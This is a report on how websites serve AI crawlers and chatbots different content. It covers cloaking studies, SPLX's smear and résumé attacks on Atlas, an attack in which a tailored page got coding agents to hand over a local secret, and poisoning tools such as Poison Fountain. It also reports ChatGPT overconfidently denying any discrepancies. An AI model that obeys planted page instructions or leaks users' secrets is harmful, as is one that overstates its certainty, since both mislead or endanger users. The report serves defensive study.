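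Six chatbots repeated facts that the server had sent to apparent browsers. Crawlers that present themselves as browsers are also part of the dispute over undeclared crawling. Kimi repeated facts sent to a long list of browser identities, and the researchers infer that it rotates through them. Chen, Canini and colleagues attached a label to each address they tested, so they could identify requests from xAI, Grok's maker, without relying on the User-Agent string. xAI's fetcher presented itself as Safari or Chrome on a Mac, used 7,774 network addresses, and typically requested a page six times for one question. A server could not identify such a visitor by name. But in the canary-token study Grok also repeated 50 facts sent to Googlebot, so hiding its own fetcher would not protect Grok from a page tailored to Google's crawler.

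Answers to the follow-up question show that a chatbot can learn little about the other versions. In a sample conversation, ChatGPT described the painter from the version it had received. When asked about discrepancies, it replied that it had found none and that its information was the most accurate available. By then, the server had sent different facts about her to hundreds of visitors. Perplexity could have detected the discrepancies more easily, because it repeated facts from both the version sent to PerplexityBot and the one sent to Googlebot.

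None of this is evidence that the text entered a model's training. The researchers prompted the chatbots to search, and they think their observation period was too short to capture much besides retrieval. Llama repeated six facts, all from one site, that the server had sent to Meta-ExternalAgent, the crawler Meta uses for training. But Meta could let its chatbot look up pages that this crawler has stored, which would produce the same answers without changing the model's weights. A test of training would require questioning new models months after the crawl, with their search tools turned off.

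### Copies that outlast the page

After the first round, the researchers took ten of the sites offline and added a robots.txt file that disallowed all crawlers to the other ten. They questioned the chatbots again one and two weeks later, and 12 of the 18 still returned content from both groups. Duck.ai, the chatbot service of the search company DuckDuckGo, stopped returning content from either group.

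The answers about the second group do not prove that anyone broke the robots.txt rules. A crawler could have collected the page while robots.txt still allowed it, and robots.txt contains no instruction to delete old copies. The offline sites are clearer evidence of storage. Their pages had been down for a week, so the chatbots must have been using an earlier copy.

An attacker could therefore show a page with false text to a search crawler and then restore the accurate version. Chatbots could continue to repeat the false claim after the server no longer held any evidence for an investigator to find. Similarly, a museum that removes a false paragraph from its website cannot correct the copies that have already been made.

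Chen, Canini and colleagues measured how long a system keeps its copy of a page after a user's question names that page. Between September and November 2026 they placed several secret codes on each test page and asked a system for one of them. Later they asked for a different code, sometimes from another customer's account. The first answer had not included this second code, so if the second answer was correct and the server's log showed no new request, the system must have kept a copy of the page.

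The OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI APIs reused pages across accounts in every completed trial. The ChatGPT and Claude apps did so in all three trials, and the Grok app in two of three. Gemini did not share pages between users, and its API fetched the page again for every question. The study served the same pages to every visitor, so it did not test cloaking. But its results imply that a server may need to send a tailored page only once to affect several people's answers, and that the later answers would not appear in the server's log.

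When the researchers changed a page, OpenAI's system began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could give the old information for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's fetcher requested the page again, about 60% of the answers still described the old version. Copies of pages on real sites could be older. When the researchers asked about 90 frequently changing homepages, 65% of Anthropic's answers relied on a copy more than an hour old, and 7% on one more than a week old.

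Websites can send a standard header called Cache-Control that tells recipients how long they may reuse a stored page. OpenAI and xAI ignored it in the tests. In mid-October, Anthropic's fetcher began reloading test pages marked "no-store", but it kept reusing pages with other restrictions. Storage can also hinder an attacker, because a chatbot that has just saved the honest page will not see the tailored one until it fetches the page again.

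### Invented subjects and misleading text

The canary-token researchers made it easy for their text to appear in chatbots' answers. The painter's website was the only source about her, and the prompts told the chatbots to relay what she said about herself even if no other source mentioned it. The facts themselves were also harmless and plausible.

Newspapers and encyclopedias also cover well-known people, so a chatbot might not read a page with a false claim about one, or might read it and rely on other pages instead. None of these experiments measured how often a chatbot would repeat a tailored page's claim when other sources covered the same subject. The museum's opening hours are more like the painter's biography, because few other sites publish them.

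*OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes how SPLX, a company that sells security products for AI systems, served deliberately misleading text to AI tools. Atlas is a browser in which ChatGPT can open pages for the user. SPLX built a website for an invented designer. Human visitors saw an ordinary portfolio, but when a request's User-Agent string named an AI system, the server sent a profile that called her a "Notorious Product Saboteur" and listed made-up failures and ethical violations. SPLX reports that Atlas and other AI tools repeated the accusations, and that neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity pointed out a problem.

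This experiment shows more than the canary tokens did, because the systems repeated planted text even when it attacked someone's reputation. But as with the painter, there was no record of the designer elsewhere that could have contradicted the page.

In its other test, SPLX put the résumés of five invented job candidates online and had Atlas score them against a job description. Four of the résumés were the same for every visitor. For the fifth candidate, Natalie Carter, the server sent AI systems a version with grander titles and added claims of leadership. She came first with 88 points out of 100, but came last with 26 when SPLX gave the same model the versions that people saw. Competing sources matter less in this test, since an employer who asks for a ranking usually supplies the résumés.

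Atlas fetched the first set of résumés from the web, but SPLX supplied the second set as downloaded files, which could have affected the scores. However, the other four candidates received the same scores both times, which suggests that the changed text caused the difference. SPLX does not report how often it ran either ranking, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Carter might have gained as much by showing everyone the inflated résumé, but then a recruiter who opened the link could have challenged it. SPLX had to build this situation itself. Chen and colleagues measured cloaking and found that text served only to AI systems is rare on real sites.

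Zychlinski tested whether a page tailored to an AI agent could make the agent act. He set up an internal website that looked like documentation for programmers. The server sent people the documentation, but when it detected an AI agent, it sent a page that required the agent to prove its identity with a secret stored on the user's computer before it could read on. Zychlinski tried this with Cursor, a programming tool whose agent can browse the web and run commands, using one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He reports that the attack succeeded with all three.

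He does not report the number of trials, and the models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how often a current agent would comply. He also did not compare the tailored page with a public page containing the same demand, which the agents might have obeyed just as often.

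## Measurements of what sites serve to declared AI crawlers

The painter's website and the invented designer's portfolio sent crawlers different text because researchers had built them to do so. Researchers measure how often other sites do this by requesting the same page several times, changing only the name in the User-Agent string, and comparing the replies. Most of these studies recorded little more than whether the site sent the page or refused. Chen and colleagues also compared the text that 4,705 popular sites sent in October 2026. They found many refusals and very few pages written for AI systems, but their method would miss a page that a site shows only to crawlers whose IP addresses it has verified.

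### Earlier comparisons

Servers send almost the same content whether or not a request names an ordinary browser. In *UA-Radar*, Intumwayase, Fouad and colleagues (2023) collected 270,048 pages from 11,252 domains with three browsers, using either the browser's normal User-Agent string or the word "None". They fetched each page twice under each string and kept only what appeared both times, to exclude content that changes between visits. Before any scripts ran, they found no page on which the string had changed the content. After scripts ran, 8.4% of pages differed, and they traced these differences to scripts for advertising, bot detection and content delivery.

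Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites of October 2024 with an automated Chrome browser, then again under two names associated with Anthropic, ClaudeBot and anthropic-ai. By comparing the lengths of the replies and their status codes, which report whether a request succeeded, they inferred that 1,433 sites (14%) refused the Anthropic names. Only 35 of those sites also restricted the names in robots.txt. Another 1,487 sites refused the researchers' browser even when it identified itself as Chrome, so the study could not classify them.

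Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, used a similar method on news sites that the organization Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for reliability. They repeated their first request at the end and excluded sites that no longer answered it normally. Requests sent under ClaudeBot's name were refused by 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites. The two groups differed far more in their robots.txt files. Among sites that had the file, 60.0% of the reputable ones asked at least one AI crawler to stay off the entire site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. A crawler that obeys robots.txt may therefore collect a larger share of misinformation even if no one tailors a page to it, although the researchers did not examine training data.

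Status codes and response lengths can be used to detect a block page, but not a small change in the text. If the lighthouse museum's server sent ClaudeBot a page listing admission at ten dollars and sent everyone else a page listing it as free, both responses would have a success code and nearly the same length.

### Eighteen requests for one page

Chen and colleagues took the top 10,000 domains in Tranco, a ranking of websites by popularity, and fetched each site's homepage and up to two pages that it linked to. They requested each page 18 times, at least two seconds apart. The first and last requests used Chrome's User-Agent string. In between, they used 15 other identities in random order, and Chrome's string once more at a random point. The series took a minute or two, which left little time for anyone to edit the page.

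Eight of the identities were AI crawlers: GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot, OAI-SearchBot, PerplexityBot, ChatGPT-User, Claude-User and Perplexity-User. Two were the search engine crawlers Googlebot and Bingbot. Four were controls: Firefox, a windowless version of Chrome that automated programs use, a common Python download library, and a research bot whose name belonged to no known company. The last was a Chrome client that asked for the page in Markdown, a plain text format that some sites offer to AI systems.

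The controls help to explain why a site refuses GPTBot. A site that also refuses the unknown research bot probably blocks bots in general, while one that refuses only GPTBot is responding to that name specifically.

Within each series, the researchers changed only the identity, so details such as the network address and the TLS fingerprint stayed the same. Like the major AI companies' crawlers, their program did not run JavaScript. Most requests came from a university campus. For a sample of 2,000 sites, the researchers also sent requests from a household connection and an Australian data centre, and tested some of the names with real browsers.

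Of the 10,000 domains, 6,648 returned a web page to Chrome. Many were national versions of the same site, including 137 that belonged to one search engine, and the researchers counted each group once. They also required all three Chrome requests to succeed. These two steps left 4,705 sites. The full campus test, including the sites they later excluded, covered 19,678 pages and took 354,204 requests.

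### Subtracting page churn

The researchers used two statistics to decide whether a crawler had received altered text. The first, displacement, measures how far the main text has changed. Software splits each copy into all its runs of five consecutive words and computes δ, the share of the distinct runs that appear in only one of the two copies. A δ of 0 means that the copies have all their runs in common, and 1 means that they have none. If r₁ and r₂ are the first and last Chrome copies and g is the crawler's copy, the displacement is

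Δ = min[δ(r₁, g), δ(r₂, g)] − δ(r₁, r₂)

The last term is the page churn. Suppose a rotating list of events on the museum's page makes the two Chrome copies differ by 0.10. If GPTBot's copy differs from the closer one by 0.12, the displacement is only 0.02. If the server gave GPTBot a mostly different history of the lighthouse, the difference might be 0.60 and the displacement 0.50. In the campus test, the software flagged a page when Δ exceeded 0.05.

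The second statistic, excess, measures added text. It counts the words in sentences that appear in the crawler's copy but in neither Chrome copy, then subtracts the average number of words that one Chrome copy adds to the other. The software applies it to both hidden and visible text. The threshold was about 8 words on stable pages and up to 16 on changeable ones.

The researchers set these thresholds using the copy returned by the third Chrome request. The software treated that copy as if it had come from another crawler, so any flag marking it as altered was a false alarm. They chose thresholds that produced false alarms on at most 1% of sites in one half of the sample, then applied them to the other half, where the rate was 0.9%.

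Without this calibration, a study that counted every difference in the text would have found differences on 7.2% of sites when comparing Chrome with Chrome, and on 7.7 to 8.9% for the AI crawler names. It might then have reported cloaking on about one site in twelve, when nearly all of those differences came from page churn.

To test whether the software could find real changes, the researchers made 1,480 test pages from 40 articles. Some pages stayed the same for every visitor. On the others, the server removed, replaced or added text when the visitor gave an AI crawler's name. The changes ranged from a few words to most of the page, and the added text was sometimes hidden, for example in an HTML comment. The software found 97% of the changes and flagged none of the unmodified pages. Displacement alone would have found 25% of the changes, excess alone would have found 89%, and comparing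 the crawler's copy with only one Chrome copy would have found 77%.

Small deletions were the hardest to find, and the software caught only 42% of them. The published thresholds imply that a single changed word can also escape. Changing one word affects at most five of the five-word runs in each copy, so on a page of N words with no repeated runs and no churn,

Δ ≤ 10 ÷ (N + 1)

This falls below 0.05 once the page has about 200 words. The excess count is unlikely to help, because the software ignores a sentence if most of its three-word sequences also appear in a Chrome copy. The museum's server could probably give GPTBot the wrong opening time for the lighthouse, nine instead of ten, without the software detecting it. A false paragraph would be much easier to detect.

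### Refusals

The researchers counted a refusal when all three Chrome requests for a page succeeded but an identity received an error, a block page or no reply within 25 seconds. The table gives percentages of sites. The figures for the household connection cover only the homepages of the smaller sample.

| Name sent | Refused, campus | Refused, household | Altered text, campus |
|---|---|---|---|
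| ClaudeBot | 27.8 | 22.7 | 4.1 |
| GPTBot | 26.2 | 21.0 | 4.3 |
| CCBot | 25.3 | 20.9 | 3.9 |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2 | 16.0 | 4.6 |
| OAI-SearchBot | 20.5 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| Claude-User | 17.7 | 13.4 | 3.2 |
| Googlebot | 21.6 | 16.3 | 5.3 |
| Python library | 23.1 | 17.6 | 2.6 |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Firefox | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Chrome, third request | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Sites refused the unknown bot far less often than they refused the AI crawlers, so most sites that refused an AI crawler were reacting to a name they recognized. But sites refused the false Googlebot about as often as the false ChatGPT-User, and the Python library slightly more often. Many sites turn away other automated visitors as well as AI crawlers. When the researchers fetched the same pages again four to five days later, 98.6% of the refusals of AI names recurred.

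Cloudflare and Akamai handled about half of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals, and their filters seem to work differently. Sites behind Akamai refused the unknown bot 32% of the time and ChatGPT-User 45% of the time, which suggests that Akamai's filters block bots in general. Sites behind Cloudflare refused them 0.9% and 27% of the time, as one would expect if Cloudflare's filters block bots on a list of known names. Most refusals came with status code 403, "Forbidden", but 3.9% came with code 402, "Payment Required".

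The researchers also tested less popular sites, as the lighthouse museum's would be, by sampling domains ranked between 10,000 and one million. This gave them 2,047 usable sites. Refusal rates for the three training crawlers were only slightly lower there, at 19.7 to 22.1%. Rates fell to between 7.8 and 10.9% for on-demand fetchers and to 3.5% for the unknown bot. Cloudflare handled about half of these smaller sites, and those sites refused GPTBot 25% of the time but ChatGPT-User only 9% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to a default rule against training crawlers.

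The table includes only pages that the program could fetch when it called itself Chrome, so every refusal in it disappears under that name. To see how much the name matters compared with other signals, the researchers used a stricter reference, a full Chrome browser on the campus network. Of the sites that admitted this browser, 10.4% refused the simple download program even when it also called itself Chrome, and 24.8% refused a full browser that called itself GPTBot. When the download program switched from an AI crawler's name to Chrome's, 61% of all its refusals disappeared on the campus network and 69% on the household connection. The program itself apparently triggered the rest.

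Automated browsers that don't use an AI company's name run into the same problem. *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) tested four browser set-ups on 10,000 popular sites from a German data centre. One was the windowless version of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. It was refused by 15.2% of sites, compared with about 7% for the other three set-ups. By default, this version puts "HeadlessChrome" in its requests. The researchers changed this to "Chrome" and revisited the sites that had refused only the windowless browser. Of the 784 that responded, 590 (75%) now sent the page.

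Some refusals would affect a human visitor too. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) compared people's browsing with that of automated programs on the same sites. Human participants could not open 3.0% of the landing pages, compared with 3.5% for AI agents operating a browser and 4.3 to 7.8% for conventional crawlers.

A refusal adds no false text to a corpus, but it can keep out honest text that would have contradicted a false page. Refusals also affect chatbots' answers. Chen and colleagues had six open-weight models answer questions about a set of pages, once from Chrome's copy and once from the copy sent to a crawler, and had another model judge whether the answers differed in substance. Even two Chrome copies of the same page led to different answers on up to 25% of pages. The share of pages with different answers was 83 to 100 percentage points above that baseline when the crawler's copy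 was a block page, and 61 to 78 points above it when the crawler's copy was shortened.

### Altered text

Altered pages were much rarer than refusals. Depending on the AI crawler's name, between 3.2 and 4.6% of sites changed the text on at least one page. But 2.9% did so for the unknown research bot, often because they send a simpler or otherwise different version to anything that doesn't look like a browser. The rates for AI crawlers were therefore only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points higher, or roughly 14 to 80 of the 4,705 sites for any one name. Googlebot and Bingbot received altered text slightly more often than any AI crawler.

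Some of the remaining difference is harmless, because between 0.2 and 0.6% of sites sent AI crawlers a ready-assembled copy of the page. To find text written specially for AI systems, the researchers used a language model to sort the passages that only crawlers had received. It marked passages on 177 sites as possibly relevant, but most of these were block notices or requests to sign in. The researchers then read the marked passages themselves, along with any others that mentioned AI, sponsorship or similar subjects.

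The final count was four sites that addressed AI systems in text they withheld from browsers. Two sent documentation written for AI programming tools, and one added an introduction for AI readers to the start of its documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, served AI crawlers sponsored copy from a bank. Three of the four did the same in both later checks.

This count covers text written for AI systems, not false text. The software looked for typical phrases, such as instructions to an assistant, and missed three of the four sites, which the researchers found only by manual review. An invented paragraph about the lighthouse, addressed to no particular reader, would have been harder to recognize. The software could have counted the page as altered, but the language model had no category for falsehoods and might have classified the paragraph as harmless variation. The researchers did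 not check whether the altered pages were true, so some of the 14 to 80 sites could contain targeted falsehoods, although the study gives no evidence that any do.

The software found phrases typical of text addressed to AI systems on 77 sites, and 76 of them sent the same text to browsers, where anyone could read it. Site owners also use channels meant for AI systems, which anyone can inspect. Of the sites with a different Markdown version, 19 addressed AI systems in it, mostly to point them to other files. Three of these tried to influence the model. Two were documentation sites that told it to trust the page over what it learned in training, and the third was a company's site that told AI assistants how to describe the company.

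Another channel is llms.txt, a file in which a site describes itself for language models. Of the 6,648 domains that returned a page, 17% had one. On about 70 sites, the file contained instructions for models on how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer over outside sources, or which of its products to recommend. The researchers tested 66 of these instructions on six models, using relevant questions. Answers agreed with the instruction 56.9% of the time when it was present and 50.0% when the researchers removed it. Warning the models that the retrieved text was untrusted lowered agreement in both cases, but the instructions still raised it by 6.7 percentage points.

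In a smaller test that Chen and colleagues cite, a developer visited 300 sites under several identities, some with cryptographic signatures, and found a handful of Markdown versions and one hidden passage. This also suggests that special text for AI visitors is uncommon, though 300 sites are too few to measure a rate as low as four in 4,705.

### Anthropic's verified fetcher

When the program in the main test used an AI crawler's name, any site that checked its IP address would have known the name was false. To find out how such sites treat genuine requests, Chen and colleagues used a tool in an Anthropic product to have the company's own fetcher open 326 URLs. They first had the fetcher visit their own server and confirmed that it used the name Claude-User and came from one of Anthropic's published IP addresses.

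Sites had refused to serve 180 of these pages to the false Claude-User. The real fetcher received 77% of them. It did not open another 14% because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out, and sites blocked it on only 2%. The rest ended in errors. Its success rate was higher behind the large CDNs, where it received 90% of the refused pages behind Akamai and 80% of those behind Cloudflare. It also received 95% of 60 pages that sites had served to the false Claude-User.

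Most of the sites that refused Claude-User in the main test had therefore refused an unproven claim to be Claude-User, and the 17.7% in the table is an upper limit on what Anthropic's fetcher encounters. The result may not carry over to GPTBot or ClaudeBot, because many owners specifically want to keep training crawlers out, and a genuine address would not get a crawler past a rule against training crawlers. The result also has little bearing on the earlier studies by Liu and colleagues and by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, which chose Anthropic's crawlers because the company had published no address list, so sites had to recognize them mainly by name.

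CDNs can observe real crawlers without imitating them. Cloudflare Radar's public *AI Insights* page shows how often AI crawlers receive each status code from sites that use Cloudflare. According to TechnologyChecker, which quotes these statistics, code 403 (Forbidden) made up 5.98% of replies in the third quarter of 2025 and 13.47% a year later. These figures count requests rather than sites, so they cannot be compared directly with the study's percentages, but they suggest that refusals have become more common. They do not show how often crawlers receive tailored pages, because servers normally send such pages with a success code.

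### Pages that only verified crawlers receive

Chen and colleagues could choose any name, but they could not send requests from an AI company's addresses or sign them with its cryptographic key. This is the most important limit on what the study can show about data poisoning. If an intruder on the museum's server checked both the name "GPTBot" and the visitor's address before adding a false paragraph, the researchers' program would receive the unaltered page under all 16 identities, and they would count the museum among the sites that treat all visitors alike.

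The malware that Sucuri described already made such a check for Googlebot. An attacker might not need an address check to avoid this study. Its requests for the same page, labelled as GPTBot, Googlebot and Chrome, all came from one campus address within two minutes, and a server that tracked its visitors could have noticed.

The figures for altered text are therefore lower limits. The test with Anthropic's fetcher hardly reduces the uncertainty, because it mainly measured access. The researchers recorded whether the fetcher received content, a block page or an error, and they chose the addresses according to how sites had treated the impostor. The test did not cover any other company's fetcher. The researchers also checked at most three pages per site, during one week, so they would usually have missed a hacked site with a single tailored page.

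An AI company could avoid the problem with addresses by running the comparison from its own network. That would take little equipment. The campus test took about two hours on one 16-core computer, and comparing the results took about two more hours of processor time.

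## Reported cases of pages made for AI crawlers

Chen and colleagues found four sites that addressed AI systems in text they withheld from browsers. Comparing copies of a page reveals little about an owner's reasons, but some owners and toolmakers have explained theirs. TIME magazine sells advertisers space on pages made for AI crawlers. Cloudflare and the maker of a program called Nepenthes want to waste unwelcome crawlers' time. The maker of Iocaine, a similar program, wants websites to routinely feed AI crawlers garbage, and the people behind a service called Poison Fountain hope to damage AI models.

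### TIME's advertisements for AI crawlers

In June 2026, TIME began making Markdown copies of its web pages. According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, the magazine hoped to appear in more chatbots' answers. Digiday's *How Time and others are rebuilding parts of the web* reports that The Economist has also experimented with a parallel version. TIME started putting advertisements in its Markdown copies on July 28, according to The Media Copilot's *What TIME Learned From a Month of Selling Ads to Bots* (2026). The first buyers were Ally Bank, an online bank, and the Project Management Institute, a professional association.

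For *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, Schmalbach (2026) requested one TIME health article repeatedly from the same machine, changing only the User-Agent string. As Chrome, Safari or Googlebot, he received about 303 KB of HTML. As ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot or OAI-SearchBot, he received 13 KB of Markdown. The health article carried no advertisement, so the difference in size presumably came from the layout and scripts that Markdown leaves out. He found advertisements on other pages, such as TIME's list of the best inventions of 2025. ClaudeBot's copy of that list included questions and answers about the bank Ally, labelled as sponsored content. The page that readers saw didn't mention Ally.

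Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, found advertisements on about a quarter of the TIME pages he collected. The ads appeared between the headline and the article and made up 41 to 70% of the bytes on those pages. They contained questions and answers. Some of the questions, such as "What online banks have no ATM fees?", are ones people might ask a chatbot, and the answers named the advertiser first. MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier* reports that The Register, a technology news site, repeated the test with the same result. TIME is probably also the news publisher that Chen and colleagues found serving a bank's sponsored copy in October.

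The two testers disagreed about whether TIME blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. Schmalbach received an error when he used that name and concluded that TIME did block it. Lane at first concluded the same after testing with curl, a common download program. But when he sent the same User-Agent string from a Python program, he received the Markdown copy with its advertisements. He inferred that TIME's content delivery network had rejected curl's TLS fingerprint, and wrote that his first test had measured the response to curl rather than TIME's policy.

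Programs that identified themselves as Meta's crawler or Common Crawl's CCBot got only an error from TIME. If TIME treats the real CCBot the same way, the advertisements cannot enter corpora through Common Crawl, but they could enter through OpenAI's or Anthropic's own crawls. Googlebot gets the same page as readers. Lane presumes that TIME does this because Google has long penalized cloaking.

TIME's server evidently doesn't check network addresses before sending the Markdown copy, since both men received it on their own machines. An outsider can therefore inspect the advertisements by requesting a page under a crawler's name. The site's published policy, in its llms.txt file, permits only OpenAI, Perplexity and two other companies, but the server also sends the advertisements to Anthropic's crawlers.

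### What TIME sells

Mark Howard, TIME's chief operating officer, told Digiday that bots outnumber people on the site on most days, and that bot traffic surges when the magazine publishes one of its lists. Each Markdown page carries one advertisement, for which advertisers pay a premium. Mobian, an advertising technology company, drafts the advertisement's questions and answers from the advertiser's brief, and the advertiser approves them. Mobian then asks AI search engines the same questions and tracks how often, how favorably and how accurately they describe the brand.

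Howard described the aim in Marketing Brew's *Some companies are using ads to influence AI agents* as "getting those brand facts into that knowledge layer of the AI", which could mean a search index, a stored copy of the page or the model's weights. He argues that AI companies must be storing the text, because chatbots send more visitors to some TIME articles than TIME can find citations for, but TIME may be missing some of the citations. The caching experiments by Chen, Canini and colleagues support his claim about storage, since several systems reused a fetched page for other users, but they are not evidence that anyone trained on the pages.

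Storage also makes it hard to count how many people the advertisements reach. TIME's server gives each request a new identifier, so each crawler visit counts as a separate view, but the page stored from one visit could be used in answers to many people or to none.

Digiday reports that Mobian's chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, tested this more directly by asking ChatGPT and Perplexity to open a TIME page, and that both responses confirmed that the advertisements were there and repeated information from them. The advertisements can therefore reach a model told to read the page. The test doesn't show whether they change the answer when someone simply asks which bank to choose, and Goodhart has a commercial interest in whether they do.

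### Perplexity's objection

In August 2026, Perplexity said it had blocked TIME's ads from influencing its search index. In Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’*, a spokesman warned that publishers who use such ads could lose standing in the index. Perplexity did not explain what it considers deceptive or how the block works.

Howard replied in September that the Markdown page was "the most transparent and cleanest way" to give a crawler the information. Each advertisement carries a label and the advertiser's name, although no rule requires them. Howard told The Media Copilot that TIME, which licenses its articles to Perplexity, had shown Perplexity the Markdown page and the HTML side by side. He added that Perplexity's crawlers had not slowed down.

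The label helps an AI company that wants to remove the advertisement, but it may not help the chatbot's user. Retrieval systems often split a page into short passages, called chunks, and give the model only those that seem relevant. Lane points out that the label is at the top of a long block of text, so a chunk from the middle can contain the bank's claims and TIME's name without any sign that the bank paid for the text.

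Oasy, an Amsterdam company that also sells advertisements only bots can see, tries to solve this by keeping each advertisement and its label in a single chunk. Its co-founder, Choy Travers, describes the method in *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (2026), published by The Media Copilot, which discloses that it runs Oasy's advertisements. Travers accepts that an AI company could still drop the label, and he would hold that company responsible. But a person who reads the unlabelled claim in a chatbot's answer and opens the TIME page to check it will not find the advertisement, because only bots can see it.

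### Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth

Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth in March 2025 as an option for site owners who want to keep scrapers away from their text. Blocking a scraper alerts its operator, who then changes tactics, according to Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025), so AI Labyrinth diverts the crawler instead. When Cloudflare's bot detection suspects a visitor of unauthorized crawling, Cloudflare adds hidden links to the page, which lead to a network of pages that a language model wrote in advance. Cloudflare reasons that no person would follow four such links in a row, so it records any visitor that does as a bot and uses the record to improve its detection.

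The generated pages contain scientific facts unrelated to the site. A scraper on the lighthouse museum's website might collect an explanation of photosynthesis. Cloudflare says it chose real facts to avoid spreading misinformation. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning* cautions that nobody has proved this precaution works. Language models make factual mistakes, and Cloudflare's announcement describes a step to remove security flaws from the pages but no step to check their facts. Still, a paragraph on photosynthesis would do much less harm in a corpus than a false history of the lighthouse.

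Cloudflare does not serve the generated pages to verified crawlers, and it marks the pages so that search engines will not index them. An honest crawler that Cloudflare hasn't verified, such as one run by a university, could be served these pages if the detection system misjudges it. The museum's staff would know that they had turned AI Labyrinth on, but they would not come across its pages while browsing their own site.

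### The tarpits Nepenthes and Iocaine

A tarpit traps crawlers in endless generated pages. Two free tarpit programs, Nepenthes and Iocaine, came out in January 2025. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* quotes the pseudonymous creator of Nepenthes, Aaron B, who released it after hearing how much load AI crawlers were putting on some sites. Anthropic's crawler had visited the repair site iFixit more than a million times in a day. Aaron B presents Nepenthes as a way to protect a site's real pages and to waste AI companies' computing power, and says there is a need to cause "real pain" to those in charge.

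Every page that Nepenthes generates loads slowly and contains random links to more such pages. The text comes from a Markov chain, a simple statistical model that chooses each word according to which words followed the preceding ones in a sample text. One site owner, in *Nepenthes tarpit* (2025), used Homer's *Iliad* as the sample. The output can seem plausible for a few words at a time but makes no sense as a whole.

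A site owner using Nepenthes links to its maze, and any program or person that follows the link can enter, so Nepenthes does not have to recognize crawlers. The owner who used the *Iliad* first disallowed the whole site in robots.txt so that the maze would catch only crawlers that ignored the file. But Zhang and colleagues found that robots.txt allowed crawlers into the public maze run by the developer of Nepenthes, so a crawler could obey the file and still collect nonsense.

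Iocaine serves pages made for AI crawlers. It works with a reverse proxy, a server that receives a site's requests and passes them to the programs behind it. In the set-up that iocaine's documentation recommends, the proxy sends AI crawlers to generated pages, which consist of strings of words, titles and links, and sends everyone else to the real site. The documentation includes the appeal "Lets make AI poisoning the norm" and the argument that AI crawlers would have nothing left to collect if everyone did this.

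On a discussion forum, someone who claimed to run an AI company said that crawlers could easily avoid a trap like Nepenthes. Aaron B replied that millions of log entries showed even Google's crawler getting caught. Zhang and colleagues tested how a tarpit affects a simple crawler by running one on Iocaine and on an ordinary site with similar pages. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. On Iocaine it found more than four new addresses per request, and it still had 5,053 left to visit when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. A crawler with a limit on pages per site would escape, as the forum commenter suggested, but it would still collect some of the generated text.

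### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain serves text and computer code that look normal but contain errors, unlike tarpit text, which a reader would recognize as nonsense within a sentence or two. Zhang and colleagues date its release to December 2025, while *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) puts it in early January. The project's website cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens humanity and adds, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An unnamed participant told The Register that the members work for major American AI companies.

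Participating site owners configure their servers to forward crawlers' requests to Poison Fountain. The service generates a document for each request, which the site sends to the crawler. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 documents in August 2026, and 98% of them were unique. Many resembled programming manuals or source code. The researchers checked a sample of 322 by hand and found at least one defect in 68%. One program saved an empty value whenever it had data to save, and a sports report described a game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a baseball team that doesn't exist.

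Owners who join give up control over what their sites send to crawlers. Between February and June 2026, the developer announced 11 new versions of the generator, all of which took effect without any action by the owners. Whoever runs the service, or takes it over, could replace the programming errors with false claims about a person or company. Visitors to the sites would be unable to notice the change, and the owners might not notice it either.

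Anyone can request documents directly from Poison Fountain because it requires no password. AI companies can therefore collect samples and use them to train filters. The service also returns generated text when a crawler requests robots.txt, so a crawler that looks for rules there will not find any.

### How honest crawlers fare

The table considers a crawler that gives its own name and obeys robots.txt.

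| Case | How the site picks out crawlers | Who else can inspect the text | What happens to the honest crawler |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | By name, apparently with a TLS check | Anyone who borrows an accepted name | It receives the advertisements if TIME admits it |
| AI Labyrinth | By Cloudflare's bot detection | Other visitors that Cloudflare suspects | Nothing, if Cloudflare has verified it |
| Nepenthes | It admits any visitor | Anyone with the link | It enters the maze unless robots.txt forbids it |
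| Iocaine | By the owner's rules | Anyone whose request fits those rules | It receives garbage if it fits the rules |
| Poison Fountain | By the owner's rules | Anyone who contacts the service | It receives faulty text if it fits the rules |

Owners who use Iocaine or Poison Fountain can keep obedient crawlers away by disallowing them in robots.txt. Otherwise, a crawler that identifies itself as GPTBot is easy to target. A scraper disguised as Chrome may get the real page, even though many owners install these tools to punish such scrapers.

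### The search for a covert case

TIME openly announced its advertisements, and the toolmakers published their programs. A more worrying case would be someone secretly serving false pages to a training crawler to change a model. Neither the studies by Carlini, Chen and Zhang and their colleagues nor the news coverage of these deployments documents a confirmed case of this. The hacked WordPress plugins used a method that would suit such an attack, showing spam only to Googlebot, but the reports about them don't suggest that the intruders were interested in AI training.

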